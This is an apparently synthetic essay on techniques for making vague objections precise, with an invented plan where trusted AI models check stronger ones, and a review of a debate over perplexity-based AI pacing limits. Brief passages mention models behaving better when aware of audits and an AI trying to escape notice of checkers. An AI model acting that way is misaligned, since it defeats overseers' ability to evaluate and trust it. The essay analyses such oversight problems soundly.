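# Turning a vague objection into a precise one: conversational techniques and how well they work

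## What makes an objection vague or precise

An objection is vague until the critic says which claim is false or which step fails. To make it precise, the critic must also say what would show the objection to be wrong. People often reject a plan before they can say what is wrong with it. An engineer may dislike a design but be unable to point to the part that will break, or a committee member may vote against a budget and give a different reason each time someone asks.

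A listener can try to make a vague objection precise by restating the critic's view until the critic accepts the wording, building a stronger version of it, looking for the belief that the critic's verdict depends on, or asking what observation would change the critic's mind. Which of these helps depends on why the objection is vague.

Many of the disputes in which people have tried these techniques concern AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. The problem gets harder as systems improve, because people can no longer check a system's work by reading it once the work is beyond them. An alignment plan sets out what developers will do at each stage to keep their systems on course, and how they will know whether it worked. *The Checklist*, by a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, is one such plan. Its first chapter covers the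 period before AI can transform society, and argues that the safety work depends in large part on access to the most advanced technology. Plans like this attract vague objections partly because they concern systems that do not exist yet, so critics can seldom point to an actual failure.

### An invented plan and an invented critic

Suppose a company trusts an AI model because people have tested it at length and can still follow what it does. The company then trains a stronger model, whose work people can only partly follow. The proponent's plan is to have the trusted model check the stronger one's work and report anything that looks wrong. Once the stronger model has passed enough checks, the company will trust it too and use it to check the next one. The plan is attractive because no model has to check one much stronger than itself.

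The critic hears this and says: "I can't find the step that fails, but this just moves the hard part somewhere else."

The critic has asserted that the plan contains some difficulty and that the proponent has moved it without removing it, so the first half of that sentence is not a surrender. The critic has not said what the difficulty is or where it went. Real judgements often take this form. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* says of why the AI of mid-2025 fell short of general human ability, "I dunno what's missing, but something is", based on the number of things that AI still could not do. The same essay describes large software projects that come together by grinding, with no moment when the difficulty visibly gave way, which leaves the author wondering whether it is really gone. Sometimes the worry proves right, and sometimes everything is fine. The critic's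 unease about the checking plan deserves about that much weight, as a reason to look further but not as evidence about where to look.

### Five things behind the same sentence

In the simplest case, the critic has a clear claim but hasn't stated it, because they were in a hurry, were being polite, or thought it too obvious to mention. When asked which difficulty they mean, they answer at once: "The trusted model won't recognise a fault that the stronger one has taken care to hide." A plain question is enough here, and a more elaborate technique would waste time.

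The critic may instead be drawing on tacit knowledge, which guides a person's judgement even though they can't state it. Someone who has audited software for twenty years may have seen many schemes in which each layer is relied on to verify the next, and may object to a new scheme because it resembles them, without noticing that this is why. Asking this critic directly for a reason doesn't work, and pressing them can do harm, because people under pressure often give a reason that isn't the real source of their objection. Asking how they react to particular cases works better than asking for an argument.

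An objection can also be vague because the critic has run several together. The critic may think that the checker could miss faults, that small errors could add up along the chain, and that the company may have had poor grounds for trusting the first model. Each objection calls for different evidence. A proponent who answers only one will leave the critic uneasy, and may mistake the critic's move to another for evasion. The remedy is to write the objections down separately and then ask which of them matter, since a long list can hide the reason that counts. Sabien's *Double Crux*, a chapter in the handbook of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques, describes people who try to win an argument by burying their real reason among eleven supporting points so that the opponent will waste effort on the rest.

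A disagreement over words or values can sound like one over facts. The proponent may use "trusted" to mean that a model has passed its tests, while the critic uses it to mean that the model would behave well when it isn't being tested. The two should define the word and see whether they still disagree. Sabien notes that this sometimes makes the disagreement disappear and sometimes uncovers a different one. When the disagreement is over values, both people might put the plan's chance of disaster at two percent but differ over whether a private company may take that risk with everyone else's lives. No test of the models will settle that, so it helps to recognise the disagreement early and argue about acceptable risk instead.

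Finally, the objection may contain no claim at all. The critic may be tired, dislike the company, or have picked up a phrase that fits almost any staged plan. The proponent can test for this by describing a quite different staged plan and seeing whether the critic says the same of it. If so, and if the critic adds nothing further, the proponent can reasonably let the matter drop. The proponent should not supply a claim for the critic, who may adopt it and leave the two debating something neither of them believed before.

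You can't tell from the critic's sentence which of these it is. It makes sense to start with the plain question, because it takes little effort, and to consider "there is no claim" last, because a critic with tacit knowledge falls silent in the same way as one with nothing to say.

### "Serious possibility"

Vague wording can also hide a disagreement between people who think they agree. *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) describes the classic example, a US intelligence estimate from March 1951 on whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. The estimate called an attack that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled, because he and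 his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

Kent then asked the other board members the same question. The lowest odds anyone gave were about 20 to 80 and the highest were 80 to 20, with the rest spread between. These members had all approved the wording of the draft, which about twenty experts had laboured over. By Kent's account, the board's failure to understand one another shook him and his colleague Max Foster perhaps more than its failure to inform its readers. The estimate was the twenty-ninth in the series, and they wondered whether the board had only seemed to agree over the previous five months.

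To remedy this, the two men made a table matching words to odds. They first assigned numbers to eleven phrases, but gave that up because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers and used five grades, in which "almost certain" meant 93 percent, give or take about six, and "probable" meant 75 percent, give or take about twelve. Some colleagues laughed at the table. Others, whom Kent called the poets, objected that it gave language a bogus precision, and Kent conceded that many readers would not notice the care a writer had taken. According to a later introduction to Kent's essay, his efforts to put numbers on such judgements did not prevail.

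The story is one participant's memory of an informal poll, written about thirteen years later, so it is not evidence of how common such gaps are. It does show that one can survive many rounds of expert drafting. If the critic of the checking plan says that it "could well fail" and the proponent replies "of course it could", the two may have odds in mind as far apart as those of Kent's board members. Asking each for a rough number takes a few seconds. The poets still had a point, because a figure that the critic invents on the spot to satisfy the listener may express the critic's judgement no better than the phrase did.

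### Faithful, checkable, decisive

When a listener restates a critic's view of a plan in their own words, the restatement should pass three tests. It is faithful if the critic accepts it as theirs, checkable if something could show it to be true or false, and decisive if settling it would change the critic's verdict.

Suppose the proponent of the checking plan says, "You think the trusted model will miss a lot. If we plant a hundred faults in the stronger model's code, you expect the trusted model to find fewer than eighty." The critic agrees, so the restatement is faithful. It is also checkable, because the company could run the trial within a week. Then the proponent asks what the critic would say if the trusted model found ninety-eight. The critic answers that the plan would still bother them, because people planted those faults and the stronger model was not trying to conceal them. The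 restatement is therefore not decisive. If the proponent had skipped the last question, the company could have run the trial and got an excellent result without changing anyone's mind. The question also leads them to distinguish planted faults from concealed ones, which neither had done before.

Sabien gives an everyday case of the same failure. A man says he supports school dress codes because they reduce distraction and soften the differences between rich and poor pupils. Research can settle whether dress codes affect pupils' concentration much more easily than whether schools should have them. If research showed neither benefit, the man might change his mind, or he might discover other reasons he had never stated.

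Restatements can fail the other tests too. "You think aligning powerful AI is hard" might be faithful and even decisive, but nobody could name a result that would settle it. "You think one AI can never check another" is an easily refuted straw man, a weaker argument put in place of the critic's own.

Making an objection easier to check can make it less decisive. A listener makes a claim checkable by narrowing it with a number, a deadline and a set-up for the trial, but the narrower the claim, the more easily the critic can be proved wrong about it and still keep the objection. Critics can also misjudge what would change their minds. Sabien uses the word "crux" for a belief that, if it changed, would change a person's conclusion. Sabien notes that two people may check the claim they agreed on, only for one of them to find that they still hold the larger belief.

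### An objection that was precise from the start

Some objections are precise from the start. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed using perplexity as a yardstick for slowing AI development. Perplexity, or pretraining loss, measures how well a language model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to do so. Lower is better. Developers then improve the model by other methods, chiefly reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training rewards success. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki argued that surprising new abilities have come mainly from improvements in perplexity. He proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

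In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes a vague early reaction from an employee of the evaluation group METR, speaking personally, who was "unclear that perplexity is exactly the right metric" for pacing, though it seemed better than counting computing power. The doubt is reasonable, but Pachocki could not have acted on it. Mowshowitz gives him more to answer by objecting that the measure covers only pretraining and that differences in developers' data and methods make their scores hard to compare.

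The fullest reply came from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he first restated the proposal, including its words about other measurements. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objected to using it as the basis for a limit and named three drawbacks.

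The first is that loss misses whatever reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan set OpenAI's published losses beside Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports these figures:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
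| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Anyone with the loss figures and capability scores can check this, and scores that rose and fell with loss would have refuted it. The claim holds, and Pachocki had already conceded it by listing among the measure's weaknesses that it misses advances outside pretraining. Since he had asked for limits on "perplexity and other measurements", the point defeats a cap on loss alone but doesn't settle which other measurements to use or how much weight to give them.

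Kaplan's second claim is that developers could evade the limit while giving up almost nothing. As 机器之心 explains it, a developer could alter the training schedule near the end of pretraining, or add a second training objective, to make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. Customers do not pay for low loss, so nobody would be worse off. Making a capability score look worse, by contrast, would mean either selling a worse product or lying. A laboratory could test the claim directly by pretraining two otherwise identical models, worsening the loss of one by these methods, putting both through the same reinforcement learning and comparing the results. If the model with the worse loss always came out weaker, Kaplan would be wrong.

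The third drawback combines two claims, one harder to check than the other. One is a prediction that under a cap on pretraining, developers would put their effort into reinforcement learning instead. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes this to incentives and adds Anthropic's point that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Nobody can observe how companies behave under a rule that doesn't exist, but their spending after any voluntary limit would be informative.

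The other claim is that heavy reinforcement learning on a small pretrained model is more dangerous than the growth in pretraining that a cap would prevent. Kaplan's evidence is automated audits of four Claude models that went through the later stages of training together. According to 机器之心, the score for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan called this preliminary and noted that the largest model also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better for the auditors. The audits also don't test the claim directly, because the four models differ in the size of their pretrained base, while the claim is about what happens when a developer makes up for a small base with more reinforcement learning. A closer test would compare the behaviour of models that reached the same ability through different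 mixtures of pretraining and reinforcement learning. It would also have to measure how well people can monitor the models, because Pachocki expects current auditing methods to work less well as pretraining improves, and Kaplan grants that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning out of sight.

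## Restating the critic's view until the critic accepts it

Kaplan restated Pachocki's proposal before objecting to it, but he was working from a published text, so Pachocki could not interrupt to correct him. In conversation, the listener can restate the critic's view in different words, have the critic correct it, and try again until the critic accepts the result. William Ury, who writes on negotiation, traces this practice at least to the Middle Ages, when theologians at the University of Paris could speak only after repeating the other side's point to that side's satisfaction.

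### Rogers's rule

The modern version comes from Carl Rogers, an American psychotherapist, who set it out in a 1951 paper published the next year. Rogers thought the main obstacle to communication was people's habit of judging a statement as soon as they hear it. For example, when someone says the Democrats are showing good sense, the listener immediately agrees, disagrees or forms an opinion of the speaker. Strong feelings make the habit worse, and a bystander to a heated argument often notices that the two people are talking about different things.

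In *Barriers and Gateways to Communication* (Rogers and Roethlisberger, 1991, reprinted from 1952), Rogers suggests a rule to try in the next quarrel with a spouse or friend. Each person may speak only after restating the previous speaker's ideas and feelings "accurately and to that speaker's satisfaction". Rogers warned that few things are harder, and that people who manage it find they must drastically revise what they were going to say. He wrote that the emotion then drains away, and both people can understand the differences that remain.

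This rule lets the critic decide whether the listener has understood. It is meant to produce a faithful restatement, but it does not directly make that restatement checkable or decisive.

F. J. Roethlisberger, a Harvard Business School professor who wrote the article's other half, described what happens without such a rule. In his example, a boss tells an employee called Bill the best way to do his job, and Bill replies only, "Oh yeah?" One boss, Smith, assumes that Bill hasn't understood and explains again. When Bill stays unconvinced, Smith can conclude only that the explanation was unclear or that Bill is stupid, and with each round Smith grows more frustrated and reasons less well. Another boss, Jones, thinks the reply could mean anything and tries to find out what Bill has in mind. Roethlisberger judged that Jones does better, though his evidence was his own experience. A proponent makes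 the same mistake as Smith when they respond to "this just moves the hard part somewhere else" by explaining the checking plan again.

Rogers wrote that if labour and management followed his rule, and each could state the other's case to the other's satisfaction, they would almost surely reach a reasonable solution. John Gabarro, also of Harvard Business School, called the two authors overly optimistic in a commentary printed with the 1991 text, because people can understand each other perfectly well and still be in conflict. He added that an employee doesn't become candid merely because the boss listens without judging. Bill will also consider the boss's motives and discretion, and whether honesty might get him fired. An engineer who works for the company behind the checking plan has the same reasons for caution. The engineer may accept the restatement "you'd like to see more testing" because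 the real objection is risky to admit.

For quarrels too heated for the two sides to follow the rule, Rogers suggested that a third party listen to each side and describe its view until that side agrees with the description. The other side can then read a calm account of views it would otherwise hear in anger. One side can begin this without waiting for the other. Rogers imagined an international group doing this for two countries in a dispute, but he admitted that therapists had so far seen the method work only in small, face-to-face groups.

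### What Rapoport and Dennett added

Anatol Rapoport, who studied conflict and game theory at the University of Michigan, took up Rogers's rule in *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960). He hoped that liberals and communists might debate under it. He thought people reconsider their views only when they don't feel threatened, so he added two steps meant to reduce the threat. After restating the opponent's view, the listener says under what conditions it would be valid. Rapoport argued that nearly every opinion is valid under some conditions, even "black is white", which is true of a photographic negative. The listener also looks for similarities, including the opponent's faults in themselves and their own virtues in the opponent.

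Rapoport meant the conditions of validity as reassurance, but they also help make an objection precise, because saying where a view holds implies that it fails elsewhere. The proponent of the checking plan might say, "You're right wherever we have no other way to find out whether the checker's report was correct." A critic who accepts this also grants that the objection doesn't apply where the company has another way, such as running the code and looking at the output. The two can then sort the stronger model's tasks into those where the objection applies and those where it doesn't, which they couldn't have done just by restating the objection.

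*Remarks on Anatol Rapoport's Paper* (1961) agrees with Rapoport's principles for conflicts between individuals but calls them difficult to apply even in favourable circumstances. As evidence, it cites Rapoport's comments on its author's own paper in the same issue of the journal, which it says fell well short of what he preached. Rapoport later narrowed his claims. In 1968, during the Vietnam War, he concluded that nobody could hold this kind of conversation with a government at war, and remarked that methods, like propositions, are valid only within limits.

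The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the method its best-known form in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), as four steps for anyone about to criticise someone's view:

1. Restate the view so well that its holder replies, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way."
2. List the points of agreement, especially any that few other people share.
3. Mention anything you have learned from the other person.
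4. Only then begin to criticise.

Dennett worded these rules, though they are named after Rapoport. In a note reproduced in *Rapoport's Rules*, Dennett explained that he had written them from memory of a correspondence with Rapoport that now seems to be lost. Dennett's version leaves out Rapoport's search for similarities and is less gentle. Dennett advised critics to point out obvious contradictions forcefully, and thought that some opponents don't deserve such respectful treatment.

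Dennett also raised the standard from satisfying the critic, which was all Rogers asked, to impressing them. A listener can impress the critic by improving the objection, but the restatement then starts to become a steelman, the listener's stronger version of the argument. The critic may gratefully accept a claim they never held, so Rogers's standard is safer when the aim is to find out what the critic thinks.

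Few people follow even the lower standard in print. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Rapoport's First Rule and Efficient Reading*, observed that writers in scientific and philosophical debates almost never obey Dennett's first rule, and that doing so may often not be worth the effort. He still valued the rule because it saves a lot of time for readers who want a quick impression of where a debate stands. The practice may be rare because the writer does the work while much of the benefit goes to readers outside the debate.

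Some teachers of writing have objected that the method asks too much of the weaker party. Catherine Lamb, an English professor, wrote in 1991 that arguing in Rogers's way "has always felt too much like giving in". Her complaint matters for vague objections because, if both people must follow the rule, a critic who can hardly express their unease must first restate a plan that the proponent has polished for months. It seems fairer for the proponent to restate first.

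### The loop, applied to the checking plan

In practice the listener repeats a short cycle:

1. Say what you take the objection to be, in your own words and a little more definitely than the critic did.
2. Ask what is wrong or missing.
3. Let the critic correct it.
4. Restate the whole objection with the correction included, and go round again until the critic has nothing to change.

A faithful restatement of a vague objection can be just as vague. To be useful, it has to be more definite than the original, specific enough that it could be wrong. If the proponent says, "You think the plan shifts the difficulty without removing it," the critic will say yes, and neither has learned anything. Asking "What have I left out?" after the restatement shows that the proponent expects a correction, whereas "Is that right?" invites a polite yes.

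Suppose the proponent of the checking plan begins, "You think the checking model may deceive us." The critic answers, "No, I think we couldn't tell whether it was right."

The proponent had assumed that the critic distrusted the checking model's intentions. The critic actually doubts whether people could judge the model's reports, even if the model were perfectly honest. That objection calls for different evidence, so if the proponent hadn't asked, the company might have spent months showing that the checking model doesn't lie and left the critic just as uneasy. The critic may not have known exactly what the objection was either until the proponent misstated it, since people can often reject a wrong version of their view before they can state it themselves.

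The proponent tries again: "So an honest checker can still make mistakes, and you think we wouldn't notice. What have I left out?" The critic says that people would notice at first, because they can still follow part of the stronger model's work. The problem arises later, when that model is checking an even stronger one. The critic accepts the proponent's third attempt without changes: "At some point in the chain of checkers, people will no longer be able to tell a correct report from a mistaken one. After that, we will be trusting each new model based on a checker's reports that nobody could assess."

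The critic was right to say at the start that the difficulty had moved, and can now explain where it went. The hard part was judging work that people can't follow. Under the plan, people instead judge the checker's reports about that work, which may be no easier.

The company could test the accepted restatement, at least in part. It could choose problems whose answers it already has, keep the answers from its staff, and see whether the staff can tell the checker's correct reports from its mistaken ones. If they can do this even on work they can't follow, the claim is false for work of that kind. The proponent still has to ask whether that result would change the critic's verdict on the plan.

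The critic's corrections do not always converge on one statement. If each correction is unrelated to the last, the critic probably has several objections, and the proponent should restate each one separately until the critic accepts it.

### Experiments on listening and paraphrasing

Few experiments have studied the whole process of restating a critic's view until the critic accepts it. Psychologists have mostly studied parts of it, such as attentive listening, paraphrasing or arguing the other side's case, and have more often measured how people feel afterwards than what they can say.

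In the most relevant work, five experiments published in 2018, psychologists in Israel and the United States tested whether a good listener changes how certain people are of their attitudes. They separated certainty into clarity, the feeling that you know what your attitude is, and correctness, the feeling that it is the right one to have.

In the first experiment, 193 people thought of a colleague they disliked, then read a scenario in which they talked with a friend who listened well, moderately or badly. With their sense of being correct held constant, their sense of clarity about their view averaged 4.83 with the good listener, 4.57 with the moderate one and 4.40 with the poor one. The gap between good and poor is about a third of a standard deviation. Good listening also raised people's sense of being correct, because people who feel clear about a view tend to feel right about it. That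 effect disappeared when clarity was held constant, with correctness averaging 4.48, 4.42 and 4.36 in the same order.

The other four experiments used real conversations:

| Participants | Good listening | Comparison | Adjusted clarity, good listening | Adjusted clarity, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | Social work graduates, listening as trained | Business students, listening as usual | 5.03 | 4.67 |
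| 102 | Undistracted students | Students facing flickering screens | 7.40 | 6.92 |
| 112 | Undistracted students | Students answering text messages | 7.72 | 7.11 |
| 186 | Undistracted students | Students facing flickering screens | 7.65 | 6.64 |

The researchers changed the answer scale between experiments, so the figures can be compared only within a row. Across all five, good listening raised clarity by a little under half a standard deviation. The last experiment, for which the researchers registered their predictions in advance, had the largest gap of the four. Speakers with a good listener also felt less anxious about the listener's opinion of them and reported reflecting more on their own thoughts, which the researchers think explains the effect.

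These findings are about how clear people felt. The questionnaire asked, for instance, how certain they were that they knew their true attitude. Nobody checked whether they could state it more specifically, name a claim they disputed or say what would prove them wrong. A critic could leave such a conversation feeling much clearer and still say only that the plan moves the hard part. Three of the experiments also used a distracted listener as the comparison, so part of the result may be that distraction muddles a speaker. And the listeners weren't defending anything. The researchers wondered whether the effect would survive if the listener openly disagreed or wanted to persuade the speaker, and a plan's proponent usually does both.

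Paraphrasing, the part of listening closest to restatement, has a weaker record. In *Active Listening In Peer Interviews* (Weger, Castle and Emmett, 2010), 180 undergraduates gave their opinions on comprehensive examinations to a fellow student, who either paraphrased what they said or simply acknowledged it. Students liked the paraphrasers more, but they were no more satisfied with the conversation and felt no better understood. Active listening, a broader skill that includes paraphrasing, did better in *The Relative Effectiveness of Active Listening in Initial Interactions* (Weger, Bell and colleagues, 2014), which compared it with simple acknowledgement and with giving advice. There, active listening was associated with high satisfaction. Neither experiment used Rogers's full rule, in which a paraphrase is only the first step and the speaker can send the listener back to try again.

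In the late 1960s and 1970s, Morton Deutsch, David Johnson and other conflict researchers, who had read Rogers and Rapoport, studied a related technique they called role reversal, in which each person presents the other's position. Muney and Deutsch (1968) and Johnson (1967, 1971), among others, assigned some people to reverse roles and examined whether they understood their opponents better, changed their own positions or reached agreement. The results varied with the issue and the situation, and did not generally support Rogers's expectation that agreement would follow. This is not surprising, because an accurate restatement can end a dispute caused by misunderstanding, but when two people want incompatible things, it makes that clearer. Learning that a disagreement is real is still a success for someone who wants a precise objection, even though it counts as a failure in an experiment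 that measures agreement.

Many people listen carefully to make the other person easier to persuade. Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025) ran the strongest test of that idea in *Listen for a change?*. In the study, 1,485 people in the United States talked with professional canvassers about unauthorized immigration in video conversations of about ten minutes. The researchers independently varied whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether the canvasser gave the participant's opinions high-quality, nonjudgmental listening. They measured attitudes immediately afterward and again five weeks later.

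The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and the change lasted. Listening improved participants' opinion of the canvasser and made them think harder about what they heard, but it did not make the story more persuasive. Santoro and colleagues did not ask whether participants came to understand their own views more precisely, so the result doesn't count against restatement as a way of making objections precise. But a proponent who restates the critic's objection probably won't persuade the critic by doing so, though the critic will like the proponent more and the proponent may learn what to answer.

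### Restatement by language models

A language model can restate a view in seconds, as often as asked, so a critic can reject one version after another without trying a colleague's patience. A model could also serve as the neutral third party Rogers had in mind, revising its summary of each side's view until that side agrees with it.

People may instead ask a model for a single statement that a whole group can accept. Such a statement serves a different purpose from a restatement of one person's objection, because a person can endorse it even if it leaves out their sharpest point. A mediator looking for common ground may rightly drop the critic's worry about later links in the chain if everyone can agree to "more checking", but a proponent who wants to know what the critic thinks needs to hear that worry.

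### When the critic accepts a wrong restatement

Rogers's rule depends on the critic noticing errors in the restatement. Fluent wording makes errors harder to notice, because the critic may feel relieved to hear their unease put well and mistake that relief for recognition of their own view. Critics who know exactly what they mean will probably still catch errors, but the technique is supposed to help critics with vague objections, who have little to compare the restatement with.

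An experiment on comforting people gives an indirect reason to worry about this technique. In *Supportive Communication and the Adequate Paraphrase*, Bodie, Cannava and Vickery (2016) asked 215 students to read one of three accounts of somebody's troubles and rate four paraphrases of it, all about the same length, for helpfulness, sensitivity and supportiveness. One paraphrase covered the events, another the background and a third the feelings, and the fourth was meant to combine all three. Across the three accounts, this made nine comparisons, and in five of them the students rated all four paraphrases about equally.

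In the first account, a student has done badly in an exam and is upset largely because the professor who set it might later supervise the student's graduate work and now seems disappointed. Of the four paraphrases, only the one about the background mentions the professor, so even the one meant to convey the total meaning leaves the professor out. Yet readers' ratings of the four did not differ significantly on any of the three measures. This suggests that a paraphrase can miss the main point and still sound kind and competent. It can't show that speakers accept wrong accounts of their own views, because the readers were not the people whose troubles they read about, and Bodie and colleagues did not ask them about accuracy.

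A critic can accept a restatement that isn't their own objection. Suppose the critic of the checking plan asks a language model for help, and it replies that the cost of verification will grow faster than the models' abilities, so oversight cannot scale. The critic says, "Yes, exactly, and better than I could have put it." This satisfies Dennett's first rule, but the critic had never mentioned cost. If the proponent asks, "Would you drop the objection if checking were free?", the critic will say no, because people still couldn't tell a correct report from a mistaken one.

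A question like that catches the error because the critic has to use the restatement, not just approve it. The listener can also offer two different restatements and ask which is closer, so the critic can't just give a polite yes. Or the listener can put the text away and, a day later, ask the critic to explain the objection to someone who hasn't heard it. If the critic goes back to "it just moves the hard part", the restatement was never their own view. None of these checks has much experimental support, but each takes only a few minutes, far less time than answering the wrong objection.

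## Objections the critic cannot yet put into words

Restatement relies on the critic to correct the proponent's version of the objection. Some critics reject every version, can't say what is wrong with any of them, and still think the plan is bad. Whether the proponent should give them more time depends on how good a judgement can be when the critic can't give the reason for it.

### How a fire lieutenant knew

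In *Sources of Power* (1998), the psychologist Gary Klein describes a fire lieutenant who took his crew into a house to put out what looked like a small kitchen fire. They sprayed it with water, but it kept burning. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. Soon afterwards the floor where they had been standing collapsed, because the main fire was in a basement he hadn't known about. He attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. Klein's questions about what he had seen and felt brought out more ordinary clues. The living room was much hotter than it should have been from a small kitchen fire, the fire was oddly quiet, and it hadn't reacted to the water as kitchen fires do.

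Experienced fire commanders usually thought of only one option, though Klein and his colleagues had expected them to choose between two. A commander recognised the kind of fire, thought of an action that suited it and imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they changed the action or went on to the next most plausible one. They were using tacit knowledge, patterns built up over more than ten years, and could do so without naming a single clue, just as a small child can recognise a dog without being able to say how.

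Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, later worked out when such judgements can be trusted. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable clues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighters and nurses meet both conditions in much of their work, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't, however experienced they are. A later review by Larrick and Feiler, *Expertise in Decision Making*, describes a clear consensus that expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

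Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he was spreading typhoid himself.

How sure the critic feels is a poor guide to whether the objection is right. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt certain he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, yet he felt just as certain about each new candidate. Good feedback doesn't eliminate overconfidence. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* surveyed 3,388 tournament chess players, who had played for almost 19 years on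 average. They put their own ability 89 points above their official ratings.

### Whether critics of alignment plans qualify

Nobody has yet seen how a plan for supervising AI far more capable than people turns out, so a critic who senses that such a plan will end badly has had no feedback on that kind of judgement. The critic is in much the same position as the political forecasters.

But the critic may have had plenty of feedback on some parts of the plan. Someone who trains models finds out within days whether a model has exploited a loophole in its scoring, or whether a test measured what its designers intended. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for being skilled at some of a job's tasks but not others, and think it is the rule among professionals. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. Both the professionals and the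 people who rely on them have trouble seeing where the expertise ends.

The software auditor who distrusts layered checking may have learned a real pattern. But an AI model might try to escape notice, unlike an ordinary software fault, so the pattern could understate the checking plan's weaknesses. It could also overstate them, if the company can test its models in ways that were impossible with the old software. The auditor can't tell which from unease alone. Klein's work gives more support to a narrower kind of unease, the sense that a situation doesn't fit any familiar pattern, because real experts are good at noticing anomalies.

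Critics of alignment plans could also write down what they expect from experiments due to finish within months. Their colleagues could then learn whose hunches to follow up, at least about the parts of a plan that such experiments resemble. *Forecasting Social Science* analysed 53,298 forecasts of the results of social science studies and, for 66 projects, compared them with the actual results. Forecasters overestimated the effects, but their average forecast was still quite informative, and academics were slightly more accurate than other people.

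Until somebody has such a record, a hunch from an experienced critic justifies an hour of careful questions. It doesn't justify cancelling the plan.

### A case first, then contrasts

The easiest way to start is to ask the critic for one concrete case, either a past project the plan reminds them of or a point in the plan where they would start to worry. The critic of the checking plan might say, "I'd start to worry when the fourth model's check of the fifth comes back fine and everyone in the meeting nods."

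The proponent can then change one feature of the case at a time and ask whether the critic would still object. The critic would still object if the fourth model were certain to be honest. The critic would also object if the fifth model were only slightly stronger than the fourth, because the people in the meeting still couldn't follow either of them. But the critic would have no objection if people could verify every answer for themselves.

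That "no" is the most useful answer, but on its own it would fit several objections, because a company that could verify every answer would also catch a lying checker and stop small errors from building up along the chain. The critic had already objected even to an honest checker and to a small step, which rules out some of these objections and leaves the claim that people can't tell whether the checker's reports are right. Restating the objection led to the same claim, but contrast questions didn't require the critic to correct anyone's wording, so they suit a critic who can say little more than yes or no.

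The critic's replies are still predictions and may be wrong. It is safer to ask for a verdict on each of two complete plans that differ only in whether people can verify the answers, without pointing out the difference.

### The critical decision method

Klein's own procedure for drawing out tacit knowledge is a longer interview. Klein developed it with Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco while studying fire commanders for the US Army Research Institute, according to *Critical Decision Method*, a short account on Klein's website. In outline:

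1. The expert picks a real and unusual incident in which their skill mattered.
2. Together, expert and interviewer put the events in order and mark the points where the expert's view of the situation changed.
3. At each of those points, the interviewer asks what the expert saw, heard and expected.
4. The interviewer asks what would have happened if some detail had been different, or what a beginner would have missed.

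Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor (1989), in *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge*, list the kinds of knowledge the method's questions are meant to draw out, including the fine distinctions an expert makes, what the expert regards as typical, and which clues were critical. The interviewer spends little time on "why", because asking it invites guesses.

The best-known results come from a newborn intensive care unit. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter interviewed 22 experienced nurses, some of whom could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses couldn't explain how, but when asked about particular babies, they described the signs they had noticed. Some of these had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and a colleague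 confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a training programme. Okoli, Weller and colleagues later used the method with expert firefighters and also concluded that experts need help to explain what they know.

The nurses' signs are impressive because other people could check them against what happened to the babies, and because nobody could have copied the new ones from a textbook. The study is weaker evidence that the nurses had relied on these signs, since a nurse might name a sign that predicts infection without having used it. This hardly matters to someone trying to improve a plan, because a true and previously unstated objection is useful whether or not it caused the critic's original doubt.

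The company hasn't carried out the checking plan, so the interviewer has no incident to go back over and can only ask about a past project that the plan brings to mind. Suppose the critic remembers a team whose automated tests kept passing while customers reported faults. Going through the events, the critic recalls that the tests and the product were based on the same misunderstanding of what customers wanted. The proponent can now ask whether the checking model might make the same mistakes as the stronger model. That is a different objection from the one about people being unable to judge the reports, and the critic may hold both.

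### The premortem

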